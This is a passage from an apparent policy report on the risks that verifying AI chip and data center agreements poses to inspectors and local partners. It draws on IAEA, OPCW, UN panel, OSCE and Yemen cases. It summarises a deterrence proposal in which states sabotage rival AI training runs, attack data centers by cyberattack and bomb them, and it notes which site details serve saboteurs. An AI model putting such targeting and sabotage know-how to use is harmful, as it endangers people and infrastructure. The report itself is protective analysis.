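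The exposure also hurt other organisations. Pakistani officials said Save the Children had links to the doctor, which the charity denied, and ordered its foreign staff to leave in 2012. That December, gunmen killed nine polio workers within a few days. The Taliban had other grievances, including American drone strikes, so nobody can say how many of the killings the CIA's operation caused.

The US government later promised not to use vaccination programmes as cover for spying, but that promise does not apply to people who count AI chips. The measured percentages do not apply to AI either, because chip counters need the trust of a few officials and engineers rather than millions of parents. But rumours that foreign researchers are spies already circulate in most closed states, and a proven case would make those rumours more believable there too.

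### Iran's accusations against the nuclear agency

The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked the next day. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had facilitated the Israeli and American strikes (Iran International's *Iran accuses IAEA chief of enabling strikes on nuclear sites* (2025)). His ministry accused Grossi of making the agency a partner in a war of aggression (TRT World's *Iran unleashes fury at IAEA chief* (2025)).

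Grossi replied that calling an agency report a green light for an attack was "absolutely absurd", according to The National (2025). Days before the attack, he had told the board that the agency could not determine whether Iran's programme was peaceful. An attacker can use such a statement to justify an attack, even though it describes missing evidence and does not authorise bombing. When Israel's prime minister announced the strikes, he cited Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, for which the agency's reports were the main public source.

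Iran also alleged that the agency had passed its confidential letters to Israel, and published documents that it said were proof (Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*). The Jerusalem Post, an Israeli newspaper, answered that some of the documents were public records of Grossi's visits. Israel could also have obtained genuine letters by spying on Iran or the agency. The allegation is unproven, but the UNSCOM case makes it hard for the agency to dismiss such claims.

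The accusations soon became threats. Cyprus Mail (2025) reported that a hardline Iranian newspaper had written that Iran should try Grossi and execute him as an Israeli agent. Britain, France and Germany condemned the threats and asked Iran to keep the agency's staff safe. An Iranian spokesman asked how Iran could guarantee their safety when its nuclear sites had just been attacked (TRT World's *Iran rejects European criticism over IAEA safety*). Inspectors had stayed in Tehran through the bombing, and diplomats worried that the fierce criticism put them in danger even after the bombing stopped. The agency withdrew them for safety reasons. No attack on an inspector is publicly known.

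The dispute resumed in 2026 over Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. In September Grossi said inspectors still had no access and satellite images showed new activity there. The same week, Donald Trump said the United States had seen activity at the site and could strike it. Iran accused the agency of helping to prepare an unlawful war, according to Shafaq News' *Tehran* (2026). Grossi's job required him to discuss the site, but anything he said about it could help justify an attack.

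Iran also criticised the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, over his candidacy for UN secretary-general. Argentina had nominated him for the post, which any permanent member of the Security Council can deny him. In June 2026 an Iranian spokesman said that Grossi's statements sounded like electoral campaigning (Abushamala (2026), in *Iran urges nuclear watchdog chief to stop ‘political statements’*). Nothing shows that the candidacy changed a finding, but an inspectorate could avoid this suspicion by barring its head from seeking such posts while in office. In November Iran was still refusing unlimited inspections, and its ambassador said that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect (Press TV (2026), in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*).

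### The hacking attempt in The Hague

On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers in the car park of a hotel next to the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. The officers had arrived three days earlier on diplomatic passports. The boot of their hired car held equipment for breaking into wireless networks, including an antenna hidden under a coat and pointed at the OPCW headquarters.

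The OPCW was then examining the nerve agent used to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, and was about to investigate an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Both cases could embarrass Russia. The officers also had train tickets to Switzerland, where a laboratory in Spiez analysed samples for the OPCW. One of their laptops had earlier connected to networks in Lausanne, near a meeting of anti-doping officials, and in Malaysia, where Russia was targeting the investigation into the downing of flight MH17.

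The Dutch expelled the men and made the case public that October. Russia called their visit routine. The evidence against that is strong, since one of them had kept a receipt for a taxi from a street beside a Russian military intelligence building to a Moscow airport.

The operation failed because a capable security service was watching. A nonprofit with twelve employees and an ordinary office network has no such protection, and it may hold the names of people who could go to prison. In 2012 hackers calling themselves Parastoo stole the contact details of more than 100 experts from an old IAEA server and published them, asking the experts to sign a petition for an inquiry into Israel's Dimona site. Those experts were foreign scientists who had little to fear from a published email address, but if a similar list named engineers in Chinese data centers, the authorities would treat them as suspects.

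An intruder could discredit a verification organisation by altering one coordinate or one number in a leaked job log, waiting for the organisation to publish it, and then exposing the error. The intruder could also publish the organisation's real files with a few forgeries among them. The organisation would then have to either leave the forgeries unanswered or confirm which documents were real.

### The end of the North Korea panel

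In 2009 the Security Council created a panel of experts to report on breaches of its sanctions against North Korea. The panel's eight members included a Russian and a Chinese expert, which made its findings hard to dismiss as Western propaganda but also slowed its work. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the panel to change a report that described sanctions breaches by Russians.

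On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen Council members voted for it and China abstained. Russia said that the sanctions needed a time limit and that the panel had become biased. Russia also had a more immediate interest, because the panel was investigating reports that it was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. Three of the panel's staff travelled to Kharkiv and concluded that debris there came from a North Korean ballistic missile. They reported this to the Council's sanctions committee in late April, days before the panel's mandate expired on 30 April.

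The sanctions remained in force without the panel. That October the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN. Its first report, in May 2025, described North Korea's military cooperation with Russia, including the supply of at least 100 ballistic missiles to Russia in 2024. A later report covered North Korean hacking and the IT workers the country places abroad under false names.

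| | UN panel | Monitoring team |
|---|---|---|
| Who created it | the Security Council | 11 governments |
| Who can end it | any permanent member, by vetoing renewal | its members, by withdrawing |
| Russian and Chinese experts | yes | no |
| Main sources | states' replies, visits and public records | members' intelligence and public records |

The new team can publish findings that Russia would once have delayed or removed. But all its members oppose North Korea, and both Russia and North Korea call it illegitimate. Governments that trust neither side no longer get the report they were most likely to believe.

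An AI inspectorate whose mandate the Security Council had to renew regularly would have the same weakness, but more seriously, because the United States and China could each veto the renewal and theirs are the training runs it would most need to check. A permanent treaty body is harder to close. Russia, for example, has voted against the OPCW's budget and lost its seat on the executive council, but it has not been able to shut the organisation down.

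### What others can do with a list of data centers

An organisation that locates AI clusters produces something like a target list, whatever its purpose. The same entry can serve several users.

| Use | Details the user needs | What the list does not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | address, owner, estimated number of chips | permission to enter |
| Sanctions | owner, suppliers, chip model | proof that a court or ministry will accept |
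| Sabotage | substations, cooling systems, contractors | access to the site or its network |
| Military attack | coordinates, the equipment that is hardest to replace | weapons and a decision to use them |

The substations and cooling units that reveal a site's power are also useful to an attacker, because a cluster has to stop if it loses power or cooling.

Some proposals for keeping the peace depend on such information. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain a decisive lead through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and fear of this is supposed to stop any state from trying. The rivals might begin by quietly corrupting training runs, then launch cyberattacks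 on data centers or power plants, and finally bomb them.

A state can make that threat only if it knows that the project exists, how far it has got and which buildings it uses. But a satellite search may flag several harmless buildings for every real site. A false alarm wastes an inspector's visit, but a state that bombs the wrong building may start a war and leave the real project running.

Under the proposal, ordinary espionage would supply most of the information, and data centers would be built far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. The proposal also argues that more transparency would make panic less likely. That may be right between two states that both accept the arrangement, but the threat of attack gives each of them a reason to bury or scatter its clusters and to treat anyone who finds one as a military scout. A researcher checking an agreement would then look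 much like someone choosing targets. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, for instance by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

States have already attacked data centers. On 1 March 2026, the day after the second war with Iran began, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Amazon. In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened the Stargate AI campus in Abu Dhabi in a video that showed the site from above. The Amazon sites were commercial cloud centers, and no public evidence suggests that Iran attacked them to stop AI training or found them on a researcher's list, which a state with its own satellites and agents would hardly need.

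### Whether to publish exact locations

Many data center locations are already public. The Federation of American Scientists notes that no complete public database exists, but that Google lists its own data centers and several directories compile others from permits and news. The federation's study also gives coordinates for sites in China, the Emirates, the United States and elsewhere, to a hundredth of a second of arc, or about 30 centimetres on the ground.

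Publishing findings lets other researchers correct mistakes, such as a warehouse mistaken for a data centre, and tells residents what has been built near them. Releasing a finding to everyone at once also gives the organisation some defence against a charge of spying, because it has given no government anything that the accused state cannot also read.

Publishing a site's coordinates adds little to the danger of attack by a large state, but more to the danger from a militia, a sabotage group or a single angry person, who may not know which building matters or where its power comes in. It may also expose a source. If satellite images could not have revealed that an old textile mill held AI chips, the security service will know from the published address that somebody talked.

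Restricting access to the list makes it worth stealing, and if a friendly government is among the few that can read it, the accused state can fairly call it targeting intelligence. The organisation also has to decide whom to trust with it, and critics will notice that nobody can check the organisation's work.

A reasonable compromise is to publish different details for announced and undeclared sites. An organisation loses little by giving the address of a site its owner has announced. For an undeclared site, it could publish the province, the estimated size and the reasons for suspicion, and let a few outside reviewers from different countries examine the exact location. It could also publish a hash of the full record so that it can later prove what it knew and when. It has less reason to publish labelled pictures of substations and cooling pipes, since readers can usually judge the claim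 without them. This approach fails if the organisation quietly sends the full record to one government.

### Money, intelligence and access

UNMOVIC's designers tried to correct the arrangements that had made UNSCOM look like a tool of the United States. Under the United Nations (2000) plan, most staff would be UN employees who could not take instructions from any government. Iraq's oil exports paid for them through a fund that the UN controlled (UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*), so Iraq could not stop their wages. Few inspectorates will have such an arrangement, because it depended on sanctions that gave the UN control of Iraq's oil revenue.

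A large contributor can pressure even a treaty body. In 2002 the United States, which paid 22% of the OPCW's budget, led a successful campaign to dismiss its director, José Bustani. It accused him of mismanagement, but he said his attempts to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention had interfered with plans for a war. The next year an international labour tribunal ruled his dismissal unlawful, but he did not get the job back.

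The groups that now track data centers depend mostly on grants and client work. Epoch AI, which built the largest public catalogue of data centers, had a dispute over the funding of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this until after OpenAI had announced a high score. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. Nothing suggests that the money altered its results, but a Chinese official who wanted to dismiss an estimate of a Chinese cluster could cite the episode.

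Inspectors find it harder to refuse intelligence from governments than money, because governments have the best satellites and only they have spies. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, a UN panel recommended after UNSCOM that intelligence flow "one-way only", from governments to inspectors. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, wanted intelligence from several sources because some of it would be disinformation. He also warned that governments would hold back their best material unless inspectors kept it secure (International Information Programs).

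The one-way rule stops inspectors from giving governments findings in return for tips, but a government can still learn from what inspectors do. If the government names three buildings and the inspectors visit one, it knows which tip they believed. It can also steer them by sending tips about its rivals and none about itself or its allies.

Uneven inspection can mislead the public even when every tip is true. Suppose one site in twenty breaks the rules in each of two countries, and inspectors examine 100 sites in the first and ten in the second. They should expect to find about five violations in the first country and probably none in the second. A reader who sees only the violations found will conclude that the first country cheats more. An organisation can guard against this by publishing how many sites it examined in each country, including those where it found nothing.

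Pressure to soften findings comes mostly from the state that controls access. In January 2020 the World Health Organization publicly praised China for sharing information about the new coronavirus. In private, its officials complained that China was withholding data, according to recordings later obtained by the Associated Press. They feared losing what cooperation they had if they criticised China openly. They may have been right, since the organisation had no power to compel China, but other governments had to make decisions in those weeks based on the praise.

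An AI evaluator with desks inside a Chinese company would face that choice every time it wrote a report. Before its first visit, it could obtain the right to list what it could not assess, as Apollo has at OpenAI, and then include such a list in every report. The list would be harder to call political because it involves no judgment about guilt. Including it every time would also mean the evaluator did not have to decide each year whether to risk its access.

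## Measures to protect intermediaries and how well they work

A verification organisation can protect its people through the law, through its working procedures, and by using devices instead of people where possible. Hardly any studies have tested these measures by comparing people who had them with people who did not. The evidence comes mostly from individual cases, and it leans towards failures.

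### Legal immunity

The United Nations (1946) convention on privileges and immunities gives UN officials immunity from legal proceedings over anything they say, write or do in their official work. Experts on UN missions have wider protection. During a mission, no state that has joined the convention may arrest them or seize their baggage, and their papers are inviolable. The Secretary-General must waive either kind of immunity if it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests.

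The difference matters because a state can claim that an official's alleged crime had nothing to do with her job. An expert on a mission should be safe from arrest even if the state makes the same claim.

| Person | Immune for official acts | Immune from arrest on any charge |
|---|---|---|
| UN official, including a local citizen | yes | no, except for the most senior |
| UN expert on a mission | yes | yes, during the mission |
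| Chemical weapons inspector | yes | yes, from arrival to departure |
| Local worker whom the UN pays by the hour | no | no |
| Nonprofit's employee, contractor or source | no | no |

Chemical weapons inspectors have the same personal inviolability as diplomats. *Los privilegios e inmunidades de la Organización para la Prohibición* (2015) finds that their organisation, the OPCW, has protected its immunities with almost no legal conflicts. This is the best record of any measure in this section, but the inspectors worked mostly in states that had agreed to admit them. Despite their immunity, gunmen attacked an OPCW convoy in Syria in May 2014 and briefly held some of the team.

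A state can also keep inspectors out before their immunity begins. In September 2023 Iran barred about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors there, as the rules allowed.

Local citizens have nearly the same formal protection as foreigners. United Nations records show that the American delegate objected in 1946 to two of the privileges for officials, those on tax and national service. Mexico also withholds those two from its own citizens but accepts their immunity for official acts. Protection differs more by type of contract, since a 1946 General Assembly resolution excludes locally recruited staff paid by the hour. A driver whom an inspectorate hires for the day would therefore lack the immunity that its inspectors have.

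The International Court of Justice has confirmed that a UN expert's immunity holds against his own government. A UN body had asked Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian, to write a human rights report, and Romania stopped him from travelling to present it. On 15 December 1989 the court advised that the convention protected him. Romania's government fell a week later, which freed him sooner than the court's opinion could have. China, like Romania, does not accept the clause that sends disputes over the convention to the court.

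The closest test of immunity for local verification staff comes from eastern Ukraine, where the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) monitored a ceasefire from 2014. Russia blocked the mission's renewal on 31 March 2022. The Independent's *Concerns grow for 3 OSCE workers jailed since shortly after Russia's invasion* reports that pro-Russian forces seized three Ukrainian employees the following month, although the men carried papers confirming their immunity. Local staff had stayed behind to close the offices, look after the drones and cameras, and oversee their foreign colleagues' evacuation.

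A Russian-installed court sentenced one of the three, Vadym Golda, to 14 years in prison for espionage. Prosecutors said he had collected information about industrial facilities for a foreign intelligence service, according to The Insider's *Germany, France and the UK demand Russia release three Ukrainian former OSCE*. A state could easily make the same accusation against someone who records where data centers are. Russia has since moved all three men to prisons on its own territory. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Russia’s unlawful detention of former OSCE officials* (2026) points out that Russia had agreed to the mission they worked for.

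The OSCE has no founding treaty that settles its legal status, and an AI inspectorate that two presidents set up by joint statement would have the same weakness. The inspectorate's local staff would be most at risk in the weeks after its mandate ended. An agreement could reduce that risk by extending their immunity well beyond the end of the mandate and giving them the right to leave the country with the foreign staff.

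In Yemen the Houthis have ignored the immunity of the UN's local staff. Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2026) reports that the eight aid and human rights workers facing capital charges there have not had adequate access to their lawyers, and that one of them had advised the Houthis' own health ministry. Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *UN Security Council marks 2nd year of Houthi detentions with renewed demands* (2026) reports that the members of the Security Council, which include Russia and China, demanded the release of 73 UN staff in June 2026. By November the Houthis had released two of them.

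Pressure from a single government has sometimes worked faster. The New Arab's *UN faces criticism after Yemeni employee dies in Houthi custody* reports that the Houthis released a Jordanian UN official within days of detaining her in September 2025, after Jordan intervened. Dutch diplomats, with help from Oman, got a Yemeni-Dutch embassy employee out after about ten months. Two cases prove little, but both detainees had a foreign government that wanted them back. An organisation could seek similar backing for its local partners by asking a friendly embassy, before the work starts, whether it would intervene if they were detained, but the embassy's interest might make them look like spies.

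A nonprofit has no immunity unless a state grants it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a private Swiss association, has negotiated immunities with most of the states where it works, but it needed a long record of keeping its findings confidential to get them. A group that publishes estimates of hidden clusters could hardly offer the same confidentiality.

### Remote evidence first, and less of it

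Organisations have much more control over how they gather and store information. The best-known guide is the Berkeley Protocol, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley published in 2022 for investigators who use public online material. It recommends that they assess the digital, physical and psychological risks before they begin, collect only what they need for a stated purpose, and preserve files in a way that a court could later trust.

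The protocol suits much of the work on data centers, such as archiving tenders or comparing satellite images. It is less useful for dealing with an engineer who wants to talk, because it covers open sources and leaves interviews to other guides. Its advice is sensible, but no published study seems to have measured its effect on safety by comparing arrests or leaks among teams that follow it and teams that don't.

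Starting with remote evidence protects people most directly by reducing the number of visits. It can also shorten the remaining visits, since a partner who already knows which gate the cooling equipment is behind can pass it once instead of driving round the whole site.

Collecting less personal data limits the damage when somebody steals or seizes the files. In February 2022 a British defence official mistakenly emailed a spreadsheet with details of about 18,700 Afghans, many of whom had applied for relocation because they had worked with British forces. The government did not find out until part of the spreadsheet appeared on Facebook 18 months later. A government-commissioned review concluded in 2025 that being on the list was unlikely by itself to make someone a target, but by then Britain had secretly moved thousands of people to safety at great expense. A verification group would create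 the same kind of list if it kept a file of partners who might need asylum.

Harmless files can also put an intermediary at risk. Arab News' *How Houthi detentions are choking Yemen's humanitarian lifeline* quotes the Yemeni analyst Maysaa Shuja'aldeen as saying that some senior Houthis sincerely believe aid workers are spies and suspect even the routine emails on seized laptops. A partner in China should therefore not carry a spreadsheet of megawatts and coordinates, even if every number in it is public. But a wiped phone full of encrypted apps may also look suspicious, so it is often safest for her to carry an ordinary phone and keep the project off it.

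An organisation can also separate the people who know a source's identity from the people who publish. One employee deals with the engineer and removes identifying details from the logs, analysts receive the logs under a code number, and editors see only the analysts' report. If each person who knows the engineer's name has a 3% chance a year of having a phone hacked, the chance that at least one of their phones is hacked in a year is about 22% when eight people know the name and about 6% when two do.

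Limiting who knows a source's identity makes the source's claims harder to check. American analysts relied on Curveball for years partly because they could not question him. Having a second employee interview the source independently would reduce that danger without revealing the name to the whole office. Chain-of-custody records also need to protect the name, so analysts can keep the file and its hash while the record of who supplied them stays elsewhere, preferably outside the country.

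### Consent, the right to stop, and money

A partner gives informed consent only if she knows who will use her information, which governments might read it, what legal risks she faces and what help she would get. Michael Spavor's complaint about how others used his conversations concerned the first two. She should be asked again before publication, because a detail that seemed harmless in an interview may identify her once it appears beside a satellite image.

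An intermediary's consent has limits, even when she signs a form. Where the law is vague, nobody can tell her precisely what she risks. She cannot consent for her parents or for a colleague named in the same job log. If she needs the fee to pay her rent, her agreement may be less voluntary than it seems. A signed form is also evidence against her, so it may be safer for an organisation to record a spoken agreement under a code number.

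The right to stop work does little to protect a partner who loses income by using it. If she earns $300 for a completed visit and nothing for a cancelled one, she has a reason to continue even when she notices a car following her. The organisation can pay her for the day either way and ask for no explanation. It should also count cancellations, because if partners have made 200 visits in a closed state without cancelling any, they probably don't believe they can.

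Interpreters and drivers need the same right and a direct way to use it. The UN experts killed in Congo may never have heard the warning about their route, because they relied on other people to interpret it. If a driver had been able to call the security office himself, he could have reported what he knew about the road.

Published duty-of-care standards mostly cover people an organisation sends somewhere. ISO 31030, a 2021 standard on travel risk, covers planning, monitoring and emergency support for business trips. A policy based on it can easily exclude a resident who drives to a data center in her own province. The Global Interagency Security Forum, a network of aid groups, has guidance on local partners that suits her situation better. Its 2020 research found that international organisations often pass risk to partners without paying for the security that risk requires.

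A court can enforce a duty of care, at least for an employee. In 2012, attackers in Kenya kidnapped Steven Dennis, a Canadian employee of the Norwegian Refugee Council, and killed a Kenyan driver. In 2015 an Oslo court found the council grossly negligent over the kidnapping and awarded Dennis about 4.4 million kroner (roughly $500,000). The ruling led many aid groups to review their security. But an informal source in a closed state would struggle to bring such a case, and suing would mean admitting to the work.

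Money for lawyers and families is the easiest protection for an organisation to promise in advance. Suppose it has ten local partners, each with a 2% chance of detention a year, and a case costs $250,000 in legal fees, family support and relocation. The average cost is $50,000 a year, but there is an 18% chance of at least one detention in any year, and $50,000 would then run out within months. The organisation should therefore set aside the full $250,000 before the first visit. Emergency grants for activists are much smaller. Front Line Defenders, an Irish foundation, usually caps its grants at €7,500.

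Five relatives of UN employees detained in Yemen told The New Arab that the salaries still arrive regularly and help with living costs, but that they hear little about where the detainees are or what the UN is doing. Their main complaint was that the UN does not phone them regularly, which would cost it almost nothing.

In China, a payment to the family from an unregistered foreign group could put them in breach of the law on foreign NGOs. Relocation has to happen before the authorities impose an exit ban. Human Rights Watch's *Houthi Detentions Halting Aid in Crisis-Hit Yemen* (2026) reports that many Yemenis who worked for the UN, aid groups and embassies fled to the south of the country or abroad. Chinese partners, by contrast, have no region outside Beijing's control that they can reach by road.

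### Devices in place of people

Sealed sensors, chips that report their location, and remote checks could replace many interviews and visits. Losing interviews at declared sites may matter little, since Harack and colleagues consider interviews severely limited when the stakes are high.

People still have to install and replace the sensors. Baker and colleagues say a verifier might need a sensor or network tap for every AI chip to keep errors small, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. One per server rack would be enough if the verifier could accept larger errors. If a site has 100,000 chips, with 32 in each rack, and 2% of the devices fail each year, someone would have to replace about 2,000 a year (more than five a day) with a sensor on every chip, compared with about 60 a year (roughly one a week) with a sensor on every rack.

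Sending the readings to the verifier over a network could expose the owner's secrets, so Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the logs on site while the owner watches, as nuclear inspectors do. They also suggest letting the owner open a random sample of the devices to look for hidden functions. This check is more important after the American antennas in Iraq, because an inspector is harder to accuse of spying if the host has already searched the equipment.

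Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to remain necessary for checking all the hardware at the start, rechecking some of it after maintenance or when suspicions arise, and making random checks that are possible only on site. They think a reasonable number of inspectors could do this work. They also argue that an inspector walking through a data center without instruments would see little beyond the layout, machines and cables she came to inspect. They advise states to keep military assets away from AI sites so that inspectors continue to see little else.

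The safest division of labour is probably for the host's own technicians to fit and repair the devices while foreign inspectors with immunity watch, because no resident then works for the foreigners. The technicians could sabotage a device, but the seals, cameras and sample checks are meant to detect this.

No one needs to visit chips that report their location, as long as the chips keep responding. But at the fault rate Meta recorded when training Llama 3, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 17 interruptions a day from faulty chips. Some of those chips would permanently stop responding, and the verifier would need the owner to return them or an inspector to see them.

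A device the state knows about can also protect insiders by giving the state another explanation for a finding. If a power meter has revealed an undeclared training run, the security service has less reason to ask which engineer talked. The verifier should not attribute an insider's tip to a meter, since one exposed lie would discredit her other findings. She can hold back the tip until the meter or another remote source shows the same thing, and then publish only the remote evidence.

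None of this works at a site the state has not declared, because nobody can openly install a meter there. The substitutes for hidden sites are satellite images, thermal images and trade records, which are safer to gather but seldom show what the chips are doing.

### When a site visit is worth the risk

Suppose satellite evidence puts the chance of a violation at a site at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. If a local partner visited and found signs of a forbidden cluster, a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the estimate to 67%. A positive result from a second remote source, with a likelihood ratio of 2.5, would instead raise it from 40% to 62.5%, about four percentage points less than the visit would.

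Suppose also that each visit carries a 2% chance of a two-year detention. That averages about 15 days in custody per visit, but the harm would fall on two partners in 100, who would each lose two years. The visit's four-point advantage does not justify that risk. The ratios are also guesses, and the advantage would be zero if the visit's true ratio were 2.5.

Other assumptions give different answers.

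| Situation | After the visit alone | After the remote source alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 67% | 62.5% |
| The partner can see the server racks, so the visit's ratio is 20 | 93% | 62.5% |
| The remote source repeats the first one's errors, so its ratio is 1.2 | 67% | 44% |
| The host has prepared the site for visitors, so the visit's ratio is 1.5 | 50% | 62.5% |

The case in the third row may be the most common, since a second satellite company photographs the same roof as the first. Trade records would usually be a better second source.

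The verifier can also start with the remote source, reach 62.5%, and then decide whether a visit would change what she does next. If she would already ask the state for an explanation at 60%, she can do that without sending anyone. But if she would make a public accusation only at 80%, a visit could change her decision, because a positive finding independent of the earlier evidence would take her to 83%.

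How often it would do so depends on how often the partner finds signs at guilty and innocent sites. Suppose she would find them at 60% of guilty sites and 20% of innocent ones, which gives the ratio of 3. Starting from a 62.5% probability of guilt, she has a 45% chance of finding them. At a 2% risk of detention per visit, that is one detention for about every 22 accusations that the visits make possible, and about one accusation in six would be wrong. If the threshold were 90%, even a positive finding would not meet it, so the visit would endanger her without making an accusation possible.

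The risk of detention is the least certain number in this calculation. At 0.1% there would be one detention for every 450 such accusations, and at 10% one for every four or five. There is not enough evidence in the published cases to tell which is closer to the truth. A verifier should therefore work out whether the visit would still be worthwhile at the highest risk that is plausible given local advice, and show that risk figure to the person who would go. If a false result could start a war or leave a very dangerous training run undetected, a well-informed partner might reasonably accept a high risk. The organisation still has to ask whether someone with immunity could go instead.

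### Whether to leave

When a state starts detaining local partners, the organisation has to decide whether to carry on. The best argument for staying is that leaving gives the state what it wanted. If arresting two interpreters ends an inspection, other states will learn that they can end inspections the same way. Leaving may also create a permanent gap in the record. Staying can help those already in custody. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has stressed that dialogue with the Houthis must continue if detained UN staff are to be released, according to WAM's *UN Secretary-General demands immediate release of 73 detained UN personnel in Yemen* (2026).

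Organisations that withdraw can also abandon people who depend on their work. According to Human Rights Watch, 15 UN and other aid groups ran programmes in 14 districts of one Yemeni governorate in July 2024. A year later, two groups were working in three districts. The UN's suspension of its activities there explains only part of the fall, because the United States had also designated the Houthis as terrorists. This concern is weaker for AI verification, since ending a chip count does not deprive anyone of food, though a few insiders who had relied on having someone to report to would lose protection.

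The best argument for leaving is that the people who bear the risk of staying rarely make the decision and may be unable to leave themselves. Sadeq Al-Wesabi, a journalist who used to work for the UN, told The New Arab that the UN had put its operations and its relations with the Houthis ahead of seriously defending its Yemeni staff. He also said that it offers to evacuate foreign staff but evacuates local staff only in extremely exceptional circumstances.

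Staying can also make a false result more credible. An auditor who remains in Xinjiang after workers have stopped talking will keep reporting that nobody complained. For AI verification this may be the stronger reason to leave, because the only purpose of verification is to produce findings that others can trust. Inspectors who can visit only the buildings the state has prepared help the state more than they help anyone who relies on their report.

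Governments can reduce the reward for obstruction when they write the agreement. Baker and colleagues note that it could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. The same clause could cover the detention of verification staff, so a state that arrested an interpreter would lose its chip imports, for example. The state would then face a penalty even if the organisation withdrew its staff. Without an agreement, the organisation can still suspend local work, continue with satellites and trade records, and publish the date it lost access and what it can no longer check.

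The two sides disagree more about who may overrule a partner who wants to continue than about a partner's right to refuse. Each partner should be able to stop at any time. A security officer with no stake in the findings should also be able to suspend the work, because a partner who is willing to continue may endanger a driver, source or relative who is not willing. A visit would then need the agreement of both the partner and the officer. Funders and governments should not have the power to order a visit, since they want the findings but bear none of the risk.

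The organisation's board should decide whether to close the whole operation, after hearing from local staff without their managers present. Some staff will need the job more than they fear the police, and promising them a year's pay if the operation closes would let them answer more freely. The board should also consult the families of anyone in detention, because once the organisation leaves, there may be no foreigners left who can ask to see the detainees. If the board decides to close, local staff who want to leave the country should go before the foreign staff, and nobody staying behind should have to pack up the office.
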